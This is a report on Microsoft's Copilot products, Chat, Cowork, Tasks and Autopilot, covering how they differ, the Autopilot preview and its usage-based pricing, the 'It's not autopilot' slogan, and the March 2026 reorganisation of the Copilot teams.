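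The app distinguishes between asking a question, delegating a task and leaving an agent to work on its own. Chat answers immediately. Cowork is for "work you delegate", according to an announcement reproduced in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026). It stops when it has a result, while Autopilot keeps working towards a goal. If the goal is to launch a product on time, Autopilot might collect project updates on Monday, remind a colleague about a deadline on Wednesday and contact a partner on Friday.

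Autopilot went into a private preview at the end of September and began reaching Frontier customers on 17 November, at Microsoft's Ignite conference. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in the conference announcements, of which only 76 were generally available, and Autopilot was not one of them. *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) reports that companies pay for it by usage, on top of the $30 licence. Autopilot's bill is harder to predict than Cowork's because the agent decides how much work to do.

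### "It's not autopilot"

In its February launch post for Copilot Tasks, Microsoft wrote, "It's not autopilot. It's a copilot". Just over three months later, it was using "Autopilot" as the name of a product category. Quickenden's article calls the new agent "Copilot Autopilot".

The slogan was about Tasks, and Microsoft's support article still says that Tasks "will not start without you specifically asking". A scheduled task, such as a summary of the user's email every Monday, follows this rule even if it runs for a year, because the user chose the job. With Autopilot, the user sets a goal and the agent decides which jobs to do, so it may remind that colleague when the user hasn't asked for a reminder or even thought of one.

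The difference is smaller for approvals. Users of Tasks may be able to approve actions in advance when they set up a schedule. Microsoft said that sensitive actions in Scout "can require" a person to sign off, so an organisation can make its agent ask before every important step, or apparently let it carry on without asking.

Microsoft could reasonably argue that it hasn't broken a promise, since Autopilot is a different product for customers with administrators and audit logs, which households don't have. But Microsoft doesn't seem to have explained why its language changed or given a date for offering Autopilot on personal plans.

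### The March reorganisation and the link to Tasks

Microsoft combined its consumer and commercial Copilot teams on 17 March, eight days after announcing Cowork. According to Nadella and Suleyman, it divided the work into four parts: the Copilot experience, the Copilot platform, the Microsoft 365 apps and the AI models.

Andreou took charge of the first, for both consumers and businesses. He reported to Nadella and would keep a secondary reporting line to Suleyman. Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna took over the platform and the apps. Suleyman remained in charge of the models and kept his title as chief executive of Microsoft AI. He wrote that he had worked on a plan to unite the two sides of Copilot "for some time".

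Suleyman also expected the new models to reduce the cost of running AI products at a very large scale. That would help with the pricing problem, because each step of an agent's work would cost less. According to Reuters, the more immediate motive for the reorganisation was to improve Copilot and get more people to use it.

Microsoft has linked Tasks and Cowork most clearly in Nadella's message, which named them together. He wrote about such products connecting "more naturally across agents, apps, and workflows". This puts them in the same strategy, but he didn't say that they shared technology or that one would replace the other.

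The original versions of Tasks and Cowork probably had little in common. Microsoft announced both before it merged the teams, and it credited Anthropic's technology only for Cowork. The personal version of Cowork more plausibly has a closer connection to Tasks, since it appeared months after the merger and its help page resembles the one for Tasks. It is still an inference that Cowork replaced Tasks for consumers.

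Even less evidence connects Tasks to Autopilot. Microsoft traces Scout to OpenClaw, and Quickenden describes a progression from Copilot to Cowork to Autopilot that doesn't include Tasks.
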